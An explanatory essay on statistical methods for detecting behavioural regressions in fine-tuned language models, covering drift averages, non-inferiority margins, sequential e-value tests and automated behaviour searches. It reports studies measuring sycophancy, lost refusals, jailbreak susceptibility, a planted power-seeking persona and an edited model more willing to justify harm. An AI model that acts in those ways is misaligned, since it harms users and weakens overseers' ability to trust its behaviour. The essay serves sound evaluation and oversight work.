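Many teams summarise a battery with an average score instead of a test. Suppose two of the 40 metrics fall by 6 points each and nothing else changes. The average falls by 0.3 points, which is about 1.4 standard errors, and a one-sided test would detect the drop about 41% of the time. If two other metrics improve by 6 points each, the average doesn't change. The largest-drop test would catch the two declines more than 99% of the time in either case.

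Fine-tuning can change behaviours in opposite directions. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four small models on mathematics or programming and measured 15 behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and acceptance of correction. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, scores rose in 28 of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour, fell in 30 and did not change in 2. The changes ranged from a fall of 26.0 points to a rise of 18.4. Averaging the changes with their signs would have hidden most of this movement, because rises and falls offset each other.

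Cancellation also happens within a single metric. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with its successor GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks. The newer model's average was higher on all three, by 1.9 to 7.3 points, but it was reliably worse on 5.0%, 6.0% and 8.3% of the questions. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more newly wrong answers after model updates that improved the overall score only slightly.

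### Average drift is never zero

Some studies average the sizes of the changes, ignoring their signs, so that gains and losses don't cancel. This average is called mean absolute drift. For supervised fine-tuning, Elcock and colleagues report a mean absolute drift of 4.96 points, which describes the changes much better than a signed average near zero.

Its fault is that chance can only increase it when nothing has changed. An unchanged metric will measure slightly up or slightly down, and both count as drift. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average size of an error is

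√(2/π) × SE ≈ 0.8 standard errors

Adding more metrics makes the mean absolute drift more stable but doesn't bring it closer to zero. In the battery of 40 metrics with 500 questions each, the standard error is 1.34 points, so a model with no real change will have a mean absolute drift of about 1.07 points. With 100 questions per metric, it would be 2.4 points.

| What really changed | True mean absolute drift | Expected measurement |
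|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.07 |
| Every metric, by 1 point up or down | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Two metrics, by 6 points | 0.30 | 1.32 |

A team that measured 1.35 points might report that fine-tuning had changed the model by that much, when most of that figure would have appeared even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. The same figure could also come from either a slight change in every metric or serious damage to two.

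The remedy is to calculate the same average in a null test and report both numbers. If the metrics are independent, the null average in this example would be below about 1.28 points 95% of the time, so 1.35 is evidence of some real drift. Subtracting the null average of 1.07 from 1.35 gives 0.28, which is far below the true drift of 1 point because independent errors combine as squares. A better estimate is to square each metric's change, subtract its squared standard error, average the results, and take the square root. Before taking the root, the expected average is zero if nothing has changed and 1 in the second row of the table, which gives the true drift of 1 point.

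For metrics based on log-likelihoods, a null test would set the comparison value too low because it leaves out question noise, so the team should instead calculate it as 0.8 times the average paired standard error. Elcock and colleagues use several such metrics. Assuming a flip rate of 10%, chance alone would produce a mean absolute drift of roughly half a point to a point on their battery. That is small compared with 4.96 points, but it is a large part of the 1.53 points they report for reinforcement learning.

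Mean absolute drift also depends on how finely a team divides its metrics. When Elcock and colleagues split the 15 behaviours into their component tests, the drift for supervised fine-tuning rose from 4.96 to 8.76 points, although the models and their answers were the same. Smaller groups of questions have larger errors, and opposite changes that had cancelled within a behaviour now count separately. Mean absolute drifts are therefore comparable only if they are calculated from the same metrics, with the same number of questions in each.

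## Showing that a model has not become worse

To show that a model has not become much worse, evaluators first set a margin, the largest worsening they will tolerate on a metric, and release the model only if the data rule out a larger one. If a team instead releases every model that shows no significant regression, it can make release easier by testing less.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the European Union's AI Code of Practice requires developers to have independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk. Developers are exempt if the model is "already proven comparably safe" or if they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. A test that found no significant regression would not by itself prove that a model is comparably safe.

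### No detected harm, or no harm beyond the margin

Let d be the measured decline and SE its standard error. With one-sided tests at the 5% level, the two release rules are

no detected harm: release if d < 1.645 × SE

non-inferiority: release if d + 1.645 × SE < margin

A larger standard error makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority rule harder. The table shows the chance of release for a metric with a 9% flip rate and a margin of 3 points.

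| Questions | No detected harm, unchanged model | No detected harm, model down 5 points | Non-inferiority, unchanged model | Non-inferiority, model down 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 49% | 26% | 1% |
| 200 | 95% | 24% | 41% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 95% | 2% | 72% | under 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 95% | under 0.1% | over 99% | under 0.1% |

With 100 questions, the no-detected-harm rule releases half of the models that have lost 5 points, while the non-inferiority rule blocks three-quarters of the models that haven't changed. But the non-inferiority rule is sometimes more lenient. With 10,000 questions, it nearly always releases a model that has lost 1 point, because that loss is within the margin, while the no-detected-harm rule blocks such a model about 95% of the time.

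Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, give an example in which a score truly falls by 0.20, four times the tolerance of 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that blocks the model only if the decline is significantly larger than the tolerance releases it 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority rule releases it 0.08% of the time.

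They also simulated a model that had declined slightly too much on one metric, by 0.022 against a tolerance of 0.02, and had improved on all the others. With 512 examples per metric, the no-detected-harm rule released it in 92.7% of trials when the declining metric was the only one tested, and in 99.7% when there were 32 metrics and a Bonferroni correction. The correction makes harm harder to detect, so under this rule it makes release easier. The non-inferiority rule released the model in fewer than 3% of trials either way. (A decline of 0.002 beyond the tolerance would do little damage, but the no-detected-harm rule would also let through somewhat larger ones.)

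The non-inferiority rule needs a lot of data, as Zhang and colleagues found with small networks that read handwritten digits. They blended an old network with a retrained one, which raised average accuracy from 94.8% to about 95.5%, but no blend passed in any of five training runs. The rule allowed a drop of 3 points on each digit, but they had only 35 to 37 test images per digit and used a very cautious error bound that is valid for any distribution of scores. At the 5% level, the bound is about 41 points for 36 images, so passing required a measured gain of about 38 points, which is impossible when the old network is already 95% accurate.

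### Reading the result from an interval

Evaluators can run a non-inferiority test with a confidence interval. They calculate a 90% interval for the change, which leaves 5% on each side, and pass the metric if the interval contains no decline as large as the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a version for clustered data, which a team needs if its questions come in groups.

An equivalence test also rules out a gain larger than the margin. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), one against too large a decline and the other against too large a gain. A metric passes if its whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin on both sides. Each test can use the full 5% level because the true change can't be both too large a decline and too large a gain.

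With a margin of 3 points, the possible results look like this:

| 90% interval for the change, in points | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 to +1.5 | Yes | Yes | Any change is within the margin |
| −2.6 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes | Worse, but by a tolerable amount |
| +1.0 to +4.8 | Yes | Not shown | Better, possibly by more than the margin |
| −4.1 to +0.9 | Not shown | Not shown | Indeterminate |
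| −7.5 to −3.4 | No | No | Worse by more than the margin |

If the result is indeterminate, the data are compatible with both a tolerable and an intolerable decline. The team needs to add questions or reduce the noise, and under the non-inferiority rule it can't release the model in the meantime.

In the refusal example, the 90% interval runs from a fall of 5.2 points to a fall of 0.8. The result is indeterminate with a margin of 5 points, but with a margin of 6 the metric passes even though the decline is statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports real cases of significant differences within the margin. All 12 models that scored above the floor performed equivalently in the two languages, within a margin of 10 points, but McNemar's test found a significant difference for four of them. The differences were at most 4.8 points.

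A non-inferiority test is enough for most regression checks, because an improvement, such as refusing fewer harmless requests, is not a problem. An equivalence test suits behaviours that can get worse in either direction. For example, a model that accepts every correction, including false ones, is no better than one that accepts too few.

For an unchanged model to pass with 80% power, the number of questions must be

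N = 6.18 × f / margin²

where f is the flip rate. An equivalence test needs 8.56 instead of 6.18, because bad luck in either direction can fail it. With a 9% flip rate and a margin of 3 points, a non-inferiority test takes about 620 questions. If the model has really lost 1 point, only 2 points of the margin are left, and the number rises to about 1,390.

Some updates change so few answers that a team hardly needs to score them, because a decline can't be larger than the flip rate. If a model's answers change on only 1% of questions, no metric measured on the full set can have fallen by more than 1 point. Fine-tuning a language model rarely changes so few answers. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) found that the old and new versions disagreed on up to 31% of items, and that the disagreement rate was a poor guide to which updates did more harm, so a high rate isn't evidence of a regression.

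### Faults that make two models look alike

Any fault that shrinks the measured difference between the models makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. The same problem occurs in medical trials when patients switch treatments partway through. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch, the chance of wrongly declaring a treatment non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

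An insensitive judge has the same effect. With a margin of 3 points, a model that is exactly 3 points worse should pass 5% of the time. Kaplan's judge recognised only 77% of harmful answers, which would shrink the measured difference to about 2.3 points. The model would then pass about 13% of the time on 500 questions and 27% on 2,000, because the larger test measures the shrunken difference more precisely. The team should multiply the margin by 0.77 as well, or correct the scores with human labels.

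A team that mistakenly loaded the old weights twice would pass every metric with enough questions. The team can guard against this by running the same evaluation on a deliberately damaged model and checking that the model fails.

### When every metric has to pass

Spotify tests changes to its app on randomly chosen users and often tracks many metrics at once. It uses the term "guardrail" for a metric that a change must not harm. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) worked out which corrections are necessary when a change must pass a non-inferiority test on every guardrail.

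The false-pass rate needs no correction for multiple comparisons if a model must pass every test to be released. Suppose a fine-tuned model is unacceptably worse on sycophancy. It passes the sycophancy test at most 5% of the time, and the other 39 tests can only block its release. The false-pass rate for the whole battery is therefore at most 5%, however the metrics are correlated.

Power does need a correction, because a harmless model now has 40 chances to fail. If each test has 80% power and the metrics are independent, the chance that an unchanged model passes all of them is

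0.8⁴⁰ = 0.00013

or about one in 7,500. Correlation helps, but if every pair of metrics had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would still be only about 19%.

To keep the overall chance of a wrong failure at or below 20%, Schultzberg and colleagues divide it among the M metrics, just as Bonferroni divides the significance level. Each test then needs a power of 1 − 0.2/M, or 99.5% for 40 metrics. The factor by which the number of questions grows is

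(1.645 + 2.576)² / (1.645 + 0.842)² = 2.9

The table gives the results for a 9% flip rate and a margin of 3 points.

| Metrics that must all pass | Chance that an unchanged model passes, at 80% power each | Power needed on each | Questions per metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 620 |
| 5 | 33% | 96% | 1,150 |
| 10 | 11% | 98% | 1,370 |
| 40 | 0.01% | 99.5% | 1,780 |

If each of the 40 metrics has its own questions, the battery needs about 71,000 questions in total, assuming the model has not declined at all. A metric on which the model has truly lost 1 point would need about 4,000 questions to have the same chance of passing. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, a shorter account for practitioners, says that power corrections are surprisingly rare in the literature on online experiments.

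Spotify's full rule requires that at least one success metric improves significantly, every guardrail passes its non-inferiority test, no metric is significantly worse, and every check on the experiment itself passes. A developer could use the target task as the success metric, the behavioural metrics as guardrails, and the null test as a check on the evaluation. If there are several success metrics, they need a corrected significance level, because an improvement on any one of them meets the success requirement.

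The condition that no metric may be significantly worse covers cases like the refusal example with a 6-point margin. But Spotify divides the error rate for these tests among all the metrics, so with 40 metrics the fall in refusal would not be significant at the corrected level, and the model would pass. A team that doesn't want to release such a model needs a smaller margin.

### Fifteen behaviours tested for equivalence

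Elcock and colleagues also used equivalence tests to determine which of their 15 behaviours persisted after training on mathematics or programming. They started with four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters that had already undergone alignment training. For each task, they trained one version of each model by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program could check.

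Averaging the results for the two tasks gave 60 combinations of model and behaviour for each method. A combination counted as equivalent if the change was within 5 points in either direction, with Holm's correction across metrics. For two of the models, the study also split the behaviours into sub-metrics and kept the two tasks separate, which gave 112 combinations. Some of these runs included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving its word probabilities away from the original model's.

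| Training method | Combinations | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60 | 18 | 32 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 3 | 47 | 10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, sub-metrics | 112 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| Supervised with the strongest KL penalty, sub-metrics | 112 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

These counts of shifts include improvements as well as regressions. All three shifts under reinforcement learning were in Llama 3.1 8B, which resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes but hallucinated more.

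This study usefully reports indeterminate results separately. They make up 42% of the sub-metric results for plain supervised fine-tuning, and a study that reported only significant changes could easily have counted them as unchanged. With the strongest KL penalty, the number of shifts fell from 32 to 13, but indeterminate results rose from 47 to 53. The penalty made the changes smaller, and the tests weren't precise enough to confirm that all of them were within 5 points.

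Some of the tests were too small to confirm it under almost any circumstances. The jailbreak test had 150 prompts, and each of the two hallucination tests had 250. Elcock and colleagues describe intervals for proportions and don't mention pairing. For an unpaired comparison of two models that both score near 50% on 250 questions,

standard error = √(2 × 0.25 / 250) = 4.5 points

90% interval = measured change ± 7.4 points

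Even if the two models had exactly the same score, this interval would extend beyond 5 points on both sides, so the test could not show equivalence. Showing equivalence requires at least 542 questions, and doing so with 80% power requires about 1,710. Holm's correction raises both numbers. With 250 questions, an unpaired test can show equivalence only for rates below about 13% or above about 87%.

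Pairing the existing answers by question could resolve some of these cases. With a flip rate of 10%, the interval on 250 questions would be ±3.3 points, and about 340 questions would give 80% power.

Holm's correction is right for listing which behaviours stayed within the margin, since each entry is another chance of a false claim. A developer who will release a model only if all 15 behaviours pass wouldn't need it. Averaging the two training tasks is less suitable for a release decision, because a behaviour that fell after training on mathematics and rose after training on programming could count as equivalent, even though the developer would release only one of those models.

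Each combination of model, method and task had only one training run, so a verdict of "equivalent" applies only to that checkpoint. The comparison between the two methods is better supported because it uses eight pairs of runs, but the methods also had different settings. On mathematics, supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate four times as high and more than twice as many training steps, so its greater drift may be partly due to larger changes to the weights.

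Measurements of the models' internal activity also suggest that much of the drift was real. For seven of the behaviours, Elcock and colleagues measured how far apart this activity was for opposite examples, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. Changes in this distance correlated with changes in behaviour, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.95 in absolute value, and all seven correlations remained significant after correction. Chance errors from a small set of test questions would not produce such correlations.

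The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, with these settings, moved most of the measured behaviours by less than 5 points in small models, but it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves alignment in general. Its reward came from answers a program could check, while the reward in the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic came partly from user ratings. Even in this study, a rule that every metric must pass would probably have stopped the release of Llama 3.1 8B because its hallucination increased.

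### Setting the margin

Applying the same 5-point margin to all 15 behaviours ignores how much their harms differ. It would allow formatting errors to rise from 20% to 25%, which few users would notice, but it would also allow harmful compliance to rise from 5% to 10%, which doubles the number of harmful answers.

Researchers often justify a margin by comparing it with other differences on the same scale. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points out of 100 because this was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and smaller than the usual disagreement between human raters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the gap between its two groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7. These are sensible reasons for calling a difference small, but a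 decline in safety can be small compared with the spread of the scores and still do a lot of harm.

Gladstone and Vach (2014) explain in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* that drug regulators use two limits on how much worse a new drug may be than the old one. The first ensures that the new drug keeps part of the old drug's benefit, typically at least half. The second is the largest difference that would be acceptable in clinical practice. The trial should use whichever limit is narrower. For a model's safety metric, that would usually be the second. For example, if safety training had cut harmful compliance from 90% to 10%, keeping half the benefit would still allow it to rise to 50%.

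A team can set the margin of acceptable harm by estimating how many extra bad answers a decline would cause and how serious each would be. If users send a million harmful requests a month, a 1-point fall in the refusal rate means 10,000 more harmful answers a month. For rare failures, the margin should be a ratio, because a 3-point margin on a failure that happens 0.4% of the time would let it become more than eight times as common. The next table shows what some possible margins would require for an unchanged model.

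| Metric | Margin | Flip rate | Questions, 80% power | Questions, 99.5% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a requested format | 5 points | 15% | 370 | 1,070 |
| Needless refusal | 3 points | 9% | 620 | 1,780 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 1 point | 9% | 5,560 | 16,000 |
| A severe failure, 0.4% of answers at baseline | 0.4 points (a doubling) | 0.8% | 3,090 | 8,910 |

The behaviours that matter most need the narrowest margins, and narrower margins require more test questions. It is therefore tempting to widen the margin until the number of questions is manageable. Gladstone and Vach suspect that this happens in medicine. In the 112 trials they studied that had a yes-or-no outcome, the median margin was 10 percentage points.

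They also calculated how often a treatment that passed would actually be worse than the old one. In their main scenario, 69% of the treatments entering trials were worse, and with the median trial's margin, a treatment that passed still had a 56% chance of being worse. If only half of the treatments entering trials were worse, the average chance would be 36%. "Non-inferior" therefore means that any decline is probably within the margin. A model that passes may still be more likely than not to have become slightly worse. A margin of zero would avoid this, but an unchanged model would then pass only 5% of the time.

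The team has to choose the margin before it sees the results, because the choice can change the conclusion. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compares ways of building a language model, five of ten pairs of models were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on the training loss, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin at which each of its results would have passed. It rightly calls these margins exclusion bounds, because they show which effects the data rule out but not whether the remaining effects are tolerable.

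*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fixed its margin at 5 points in advance and compared models on 635 paired items. One model passed, but another comparison would have needed a margin of 7 points to pass. The paper reported that result as near-parity instead of widening the margin. Readers need both the margin and the interval to know how large a decline is compatible with a claim like OpenAI's that GPT-5.4 Thinking performs "on par" with the previous model.

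A margin on an average also does not limit how much particular answers can change. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) reports that training a model on medicine could change a tenth of its legal answers without changing its average accuracy on law. An especially dangerous category of request therefore needs its own metric and margin.

### Small declines that add up

A common objection to margins is that they permit slow decline. Suppose each update lowers the refusal rate by 1 percentage point, and the team compares it with the previous release on 1,780 questions, using a margin of 3 points. Each update has about an 88% chance of passing. After ten updates, the refusal rate will have fallen from 90% to about 81% on average, although no release exceeded its margin, and harmful compliance will have nearly doubled.

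Medical researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, using a diagnostic program with a 5-point margin on two measures of accuracy. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version let both measures fall well below their original levels, even though it required every update to improve at least one of them.

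Comparing every update with the original model stops this kind of decline. In the refusal example, an update that brought the total fall to 3 points would pass only 5% of the time. But a fixed reference doesn't protect later improvements. If refusal had risen to 96% over several releases, an update that took it back to 90% would pass easily. Feng and colleagues also simulated a case where the proposed models first improved and then alternately worsened and improved. Comparing only with the original gave the worst results in that simulation.

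Their solution is to require each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. The policy tests the update against these versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure, so each comparison can use the full significance level. This controlled the decline in the first simulation. In the second, however, the policy that compared updates only with the last approved version had the best average performance, because good updates passed its tests more easily. A developer of language models could apply the stricter policy by keeping the answers of earlier releases and rescoring them with the current judge.

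Zhang and colleagues mention another option, a cumulative budget for decline. If the refusal rate may fall by 3 points over ten updates, dividing that margin equally would give each update 0.3 points, and a single test with 80% power would take about 62,000 questions. Comparing each update with a fixed reference limits the total decline to 3 points with about 620 questions per test.

The reference model also has to be good enough. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that matching a standard treatment means little if there was never much evidence for the standard. A model that refuses only 60% of jailbreaks can pass every comparison with an equally weak predecessor, so a team should also set a minimum acceptable score for each critical behaviour.

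## Repeated checks and behaviours found by searching

Corrections for multiple testing depend on knowing how many tests a team ran, which can be many more than the p-values in its report. A team may check the refusal score after every batch of questions and stop once the result looks clear, or test ten checkpoints and report on one. It may also read thousands of outputs, notice that the new model seems to apologise less, and only then decide to test for that.

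### Stopping when the result looks clear

Suppose fine-tuning changed nothing, and the team tests the refusal metric after every 100 requests, up to 500. It stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5%. This gives chance five opportunities to produce a false alarm, although they overlap, because each test includes all the earlier data. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the overall false-alarm rate for repeated tests of this kind:

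| Number of looks at the data | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

*Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* explains that if researchers keep testing the data as they accumulate, without limit, the p-value will eventually fall below 0.05 even if the true effect is zero.

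Repeated checks also make a non-inferiority test too lenient. If the team checks up to five times and stops as soon as the model passes, a model that is worse by exactly the margin will pass about 13% of the time instead of 5%. Retraining until a model passes raises the error rate further. If five retrained models are all worse by exactly the margin and each is tested on its own set of questions, at least one will pass 23% of the time.

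Testing many checkpoints causes a similar problem. Suppose ten checkpoints all behave exactly like the baseline, and answer noise alone produces the 9% flip rate on 500 requests. At least one checkpoint will still differ significantly from the baseline about 29% of the time. The highest refusal score among the ten will average about 1.5 points above the baseline's. Choosing the checkpoint with that score could therefore hide a real fall of 1.5 points, so the team should test the chosen checkpoint again.

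A team that plans its checks in advance can use a stricter significance threshold at each one. With five equally spaced checks, a threshold of about 1.6% at each check keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. If the team doesn't know in advance when it will stop checking, it needs a test that remains valid whenever it stops.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

An e-value measures evidence as the result of a bet. A bettor starts with $1 and bets that the model has got worse, at odds that would be fair if it hadn't. The e-value is the money the bettor ends with. Formally, it is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

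In a paired comparison, the bettor can bet on each flip. If the model has not changed, a flip is equally likely to be a lost refusal or a gained one. Suppose the bettor always stakes a third of the money on a lost refusal. Each lost refusal then multiplies the money by 4/3 and each gained refusal multiplies it by 2/3, which average to 1, so the bet is fair.

The refusal example had 30 lost refusals and 15 gained ones. Suppose they arrived in five batches of 100 requests:

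| Batch | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Multiplier for this batch | Money so far | Ordinary one-sided p-value so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.83 | $0.83 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.44 | $3.70 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.66 | $6.15 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.62 | $3.84 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 3.33 | $12.79 | 0.018 |

A team that used the ordinary test and stopped at the first significant result would have reported a decline after the third batch. After the fourth batch, the decline would no longer have been significant.

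With the bet, the team flags the metric if the money ever reaches $20. If the model has not changed, this happens at most 5% of the time. If it happened more often, a bettor who started with $1 and stopped at $20 would end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. In general, the chance that $1 ever grows to $1/α in a fair game is at most α, which is known as Ville's inequality.

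This method has less power than an ordinary test planned for exactly 500 requests. Here the money never reaches $20, so the team would not flag refusal, although the ordinary test would. A different fixed stake would not have helped, because a third is the best one for these results. But the team can keep testing, and if the next 500 requests gave the same results, the money would grow to more than $160.

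Wang and Ramdas (2020) explain in *False discovery rate control with e-values* that multiplying e-values is valid only if each new bet is fair given everything that came before. New requests meet this condition, but new answers to the same requests do not if the team wants to judge refusal in general, because a set of requests that happened to favour the baseline will favour it again. The team can then average the e-values instead, which is always valid.

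*Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, converts this kind of evidence into p-values that remain valid whenever the team stops, and proves that the Bonferroni correction still works on them. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey data with no real effect and tested after every 10 respondents. Ordinary p-values severely inflated the false positive rate, while anytime-valid p-values kept it below 5%.

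Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied a betting test to fine-tuned models. The original and the altered model answer the same prompts, a classifier scores the answers for toxicity, and a small neural network learns from earlier batches how to bet on the next. The researchers removed the safety training from three models and saved ten altered checkpoints of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least changed Llama checkpoints almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

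The test can also allow a tolerance, which works like a margin by reducing the winnings from every bet. But the tolerance is a distance between two distributions of scores, so it is hard to translate into a number of extra harmful answers. The test also detects improvements, so a team has to look at the scores to tell whether a change is a regression.

### Using e-values on many metrics

Wang and Ramdas also adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg method to e-values. Their e-BH procedure ranks the K metrics from the largest e-value to the smallest and compares the k-th with K/(0.05 × k). Like the original method, it flags every metric down to the last one that reaches its threshold. Here is an example with five metrics:

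| Metric | e-value | Threshold | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 140 | 100 | Yes |
| Truthfulness | 45 | 50 | Yes |
| Social bias | 36 | 33.3 | Yes |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 12.8 | 25 | No |
| Privacy | 0.6 | 20 | No |

Truthfulness is below its own threshold, but the procedure flags it because social bias, one place lower, reaches its threshold.

The false discovery rate stays at or below 5% however the metrics are correlated. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) outlines the proof, which is short. If the procedure flags R metrics, each of them has an e-value of at least K/(0.05 × R). Each false alarm makes up 1/R of the flags, and 1/R is at most 0.05/K times that metric's e-value. Adding these up gives

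share of flags that are false ≤ (0.05 / K) × sum of the e-values of the unchanged metrics

Each unchanged metric has an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected sum is at most K and the expected share is at most 5%. These bounds hold even when the metrics are correlated, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg method does not guarantee control of the false discovery rate under every kind of dependence between tests. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) reports that the worst kind can multiply the rate by roughly the logarithm of the number of tests, which is about 4 for 40 metrics. e-BH has this guarantee but misses more regressions. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH's actual false discovery rate is often far below the target, which reduces its power.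 For a fixed battery tested once, ordinary p-values are usually the better choice. E-values are more useful when earlier results influence what the team tests next.

### Behaviours that an AI search reports

When an AI agent searches for unknown behaviours, its earlier results always influence what it does next. It questions a model, forms a hypothesis from the answers, asks more questions and finally reports its conclusions. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measures how often such reports are wrong, using five tasks. In one, the agent looked for dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. In another, it looked for prompts that make an image model favour cats of a particular colour.

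Madras and colleagues tried five search methods from earlier work, from asking the model to describe itself to running an agent that keeps a research log. None of these methods included a statistical test, so they tested each reported behaviour on 100 new queries. About half of the p-values for absent behaviours should exceed 0.5, so doubling the total number of p-values above 0.5 gives an estimate of how many reports were false.

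The false discovery rates ranged from 0.4 to 0.95, so even with the better methods, about two in five reported findings were false. Rates for individual tasks varied more widely, from 0.08 to 1.00. A team that trusted such a search to find regressions would spend much of its time on behaviours that don't exist.

Madras and colleagues then added e-BH to each method. The search used half of the queries, and the other half tested the behaviours it proposed. They converted each p-value to an e-value with the formula

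e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. They then ran e-BH with a target of 10%. This brought the false discovery rate down to around the target, although it remained as high as 0.29 for one method on one image task, possibly because some hypotheses were too vague to test properly. The methods also found 36% fewer true behaviours on average with the same number of queries.

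Part of the loss arises because e-BH needs the number of hypotheses, K, in advance. With 900 queries in batches of 30, a search could test up to 30 hypotheses, so the team has to set K to 30. If the search spends three batches on each hypothesis, it will test only ten, and every threshold will be three times as high as necessary. Setting K afterwards to the number actually tested would invalidate the proof, because that number can depend on chance. For example, a search might stop proposing hypotheses after an early one gets a high e-value by chance, and the smaller K would then lower the threshold that e-value has to meet.

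Their new method, DISCO, can use the actual number because it restricts what the search may do and see. Its guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The search stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a preset maximum (50 in these experiments) or after a preset number of batches (three).
- When the agent chooses what to test next, it sees only the broad range that each e-value falls in, and never the model's answers.
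- If a behaviour is absent, its p-values follow a known distribution.
- Each answer depends only on the current prompt, which is true of a fixed model without memory.

The guarantee can fail if an absent behaviour reaches the maximum e-value by luck. Madras and colleagues put the chance of this at about 3% per run on average. The table compares the average number of true behaviours found per run:

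| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the five earlier searches, with e-BH | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Batch-by-batch search with e-BH, K fixed in advance | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because that method searches much as DISCO does. DISCO showed no clear gain on a task about completing symmetrical patterns, where both methods found about one true behaviour per run. Its estimated false discovery rate was about 1% or less on average, far below the 10% target, so it is probably still stricter than necessary.

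The same AI models ran the searches and the checks, so a mistake in how they scored answers could have gone undetected in both. None of the tasks involved safety or compared a model with its fine-tuned version, although the agents' statistical tools included McNemar's test, which could handle such a comparison.

### Searching for the side effects of a change

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, did compare models before and after a change. Their method has four steps:

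1. Group a large set of prompts by topic and have both models answer them.
2. For each group, show GPT-5 about 20 answers from each model and ask for a short description of how the models differ.
3. Give a cheaper model this description and one answer to a prompt that GPT-5 has not seen, without revealing who wrote it. The cheaper model rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits each side of the description. Repeat this 80 to 400 times.
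4. Test whether the ratings separate the two models, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to all the descriptions from the same set of prompts.

Separate prompts are essential in step 3 because GPT-5 will find some difference between any two sets of 20 answers, and testing its description of that difference on the same answers would nearly always seem to confirm it.

In a trial with 36 planted personas, such as an interest in acquiring power, the method found the persona in every run. The criterion for success was lenient, because a run needed only one matching description from any of 35 groups of prompts. On average, 65% of the groups revealed the persona. Each description cost about 9 cents in the later experiments.

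The next table shows how many descriptions passed the test for three real changes to Llama models, averaged over three runs:

| Change to the model | Personality statements (135 descriptions) | Unfinished Wikipedia sentences (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

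The edited model shows why such a search is useful. One of the ten edits had changed the answer to a question to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the model began to bring up Albanian and Soviet politics in unrelated answers. It also seemed more willing to justify harm. A standard test of yes-or-no answers to the same personality statements showed almost no change, and few teams would have thought to measure mentions of Albanian politics.

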